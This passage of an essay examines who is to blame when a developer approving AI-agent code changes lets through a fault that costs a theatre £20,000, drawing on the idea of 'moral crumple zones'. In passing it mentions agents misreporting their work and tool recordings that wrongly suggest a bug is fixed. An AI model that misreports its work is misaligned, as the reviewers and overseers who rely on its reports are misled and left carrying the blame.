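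The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the system and the companies behind it. An approval button could easily put a developer in this position. The repository records Ana's name on the merge but not the decisions that made a proper review impossible.

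The usual reply is that the developer chose to work this way. A driver who falls asleep cannot steer, but is still to blame for driving while exhausted. Likewise, a developer who starts 20 agents when she could have started three, gives them access to the payment system and skims the results has made the later mistake likely. The reply is strong against a freelancer who makes all these choices alone, and against someone who submits large amounts of code they haven't read to an open-source project.

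The reply fails when someone else made the choices. Ana did not choose the target of 20 approvals, and she may not be able to refuse it. Her employer may also have picked the agent, its permissions and the tests. In that case the reply still shows that a person is responsible, but that person is her manager, not Ana.

The reply also assumes that whoever chose the process understood its risks. If a tool's interface suggests that a recording proves a bug is fixed, or a setting allows more than its label implies, the tool's maker bears some of the responsibility. A developer who has read the warnings and seen agents misreport their work a few times has less excuse.

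Even with a sensible workload, careful reviewers would miss some faults. It would be wrong to blame Ana for a fault that a competent colleague would also have overlooked. But someone still has to repair the exchange, explain to customers what happened and cover the loss. The theatre can reasonably owe all of this even if nobody there was careless, because it decided to use agents and gets the benefit. Product liability applies the same idea to manufacturers.

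The theatre could make Ana's responsibility for the payment code fair by giving her control over it. She would need access to the agents' logs and the authority to reject changes, limit how many arrive each day and restrict what the agents can reach. If the manager keeps those powers and insists on 20 approvals a day, the manager should answer for the £20,000.
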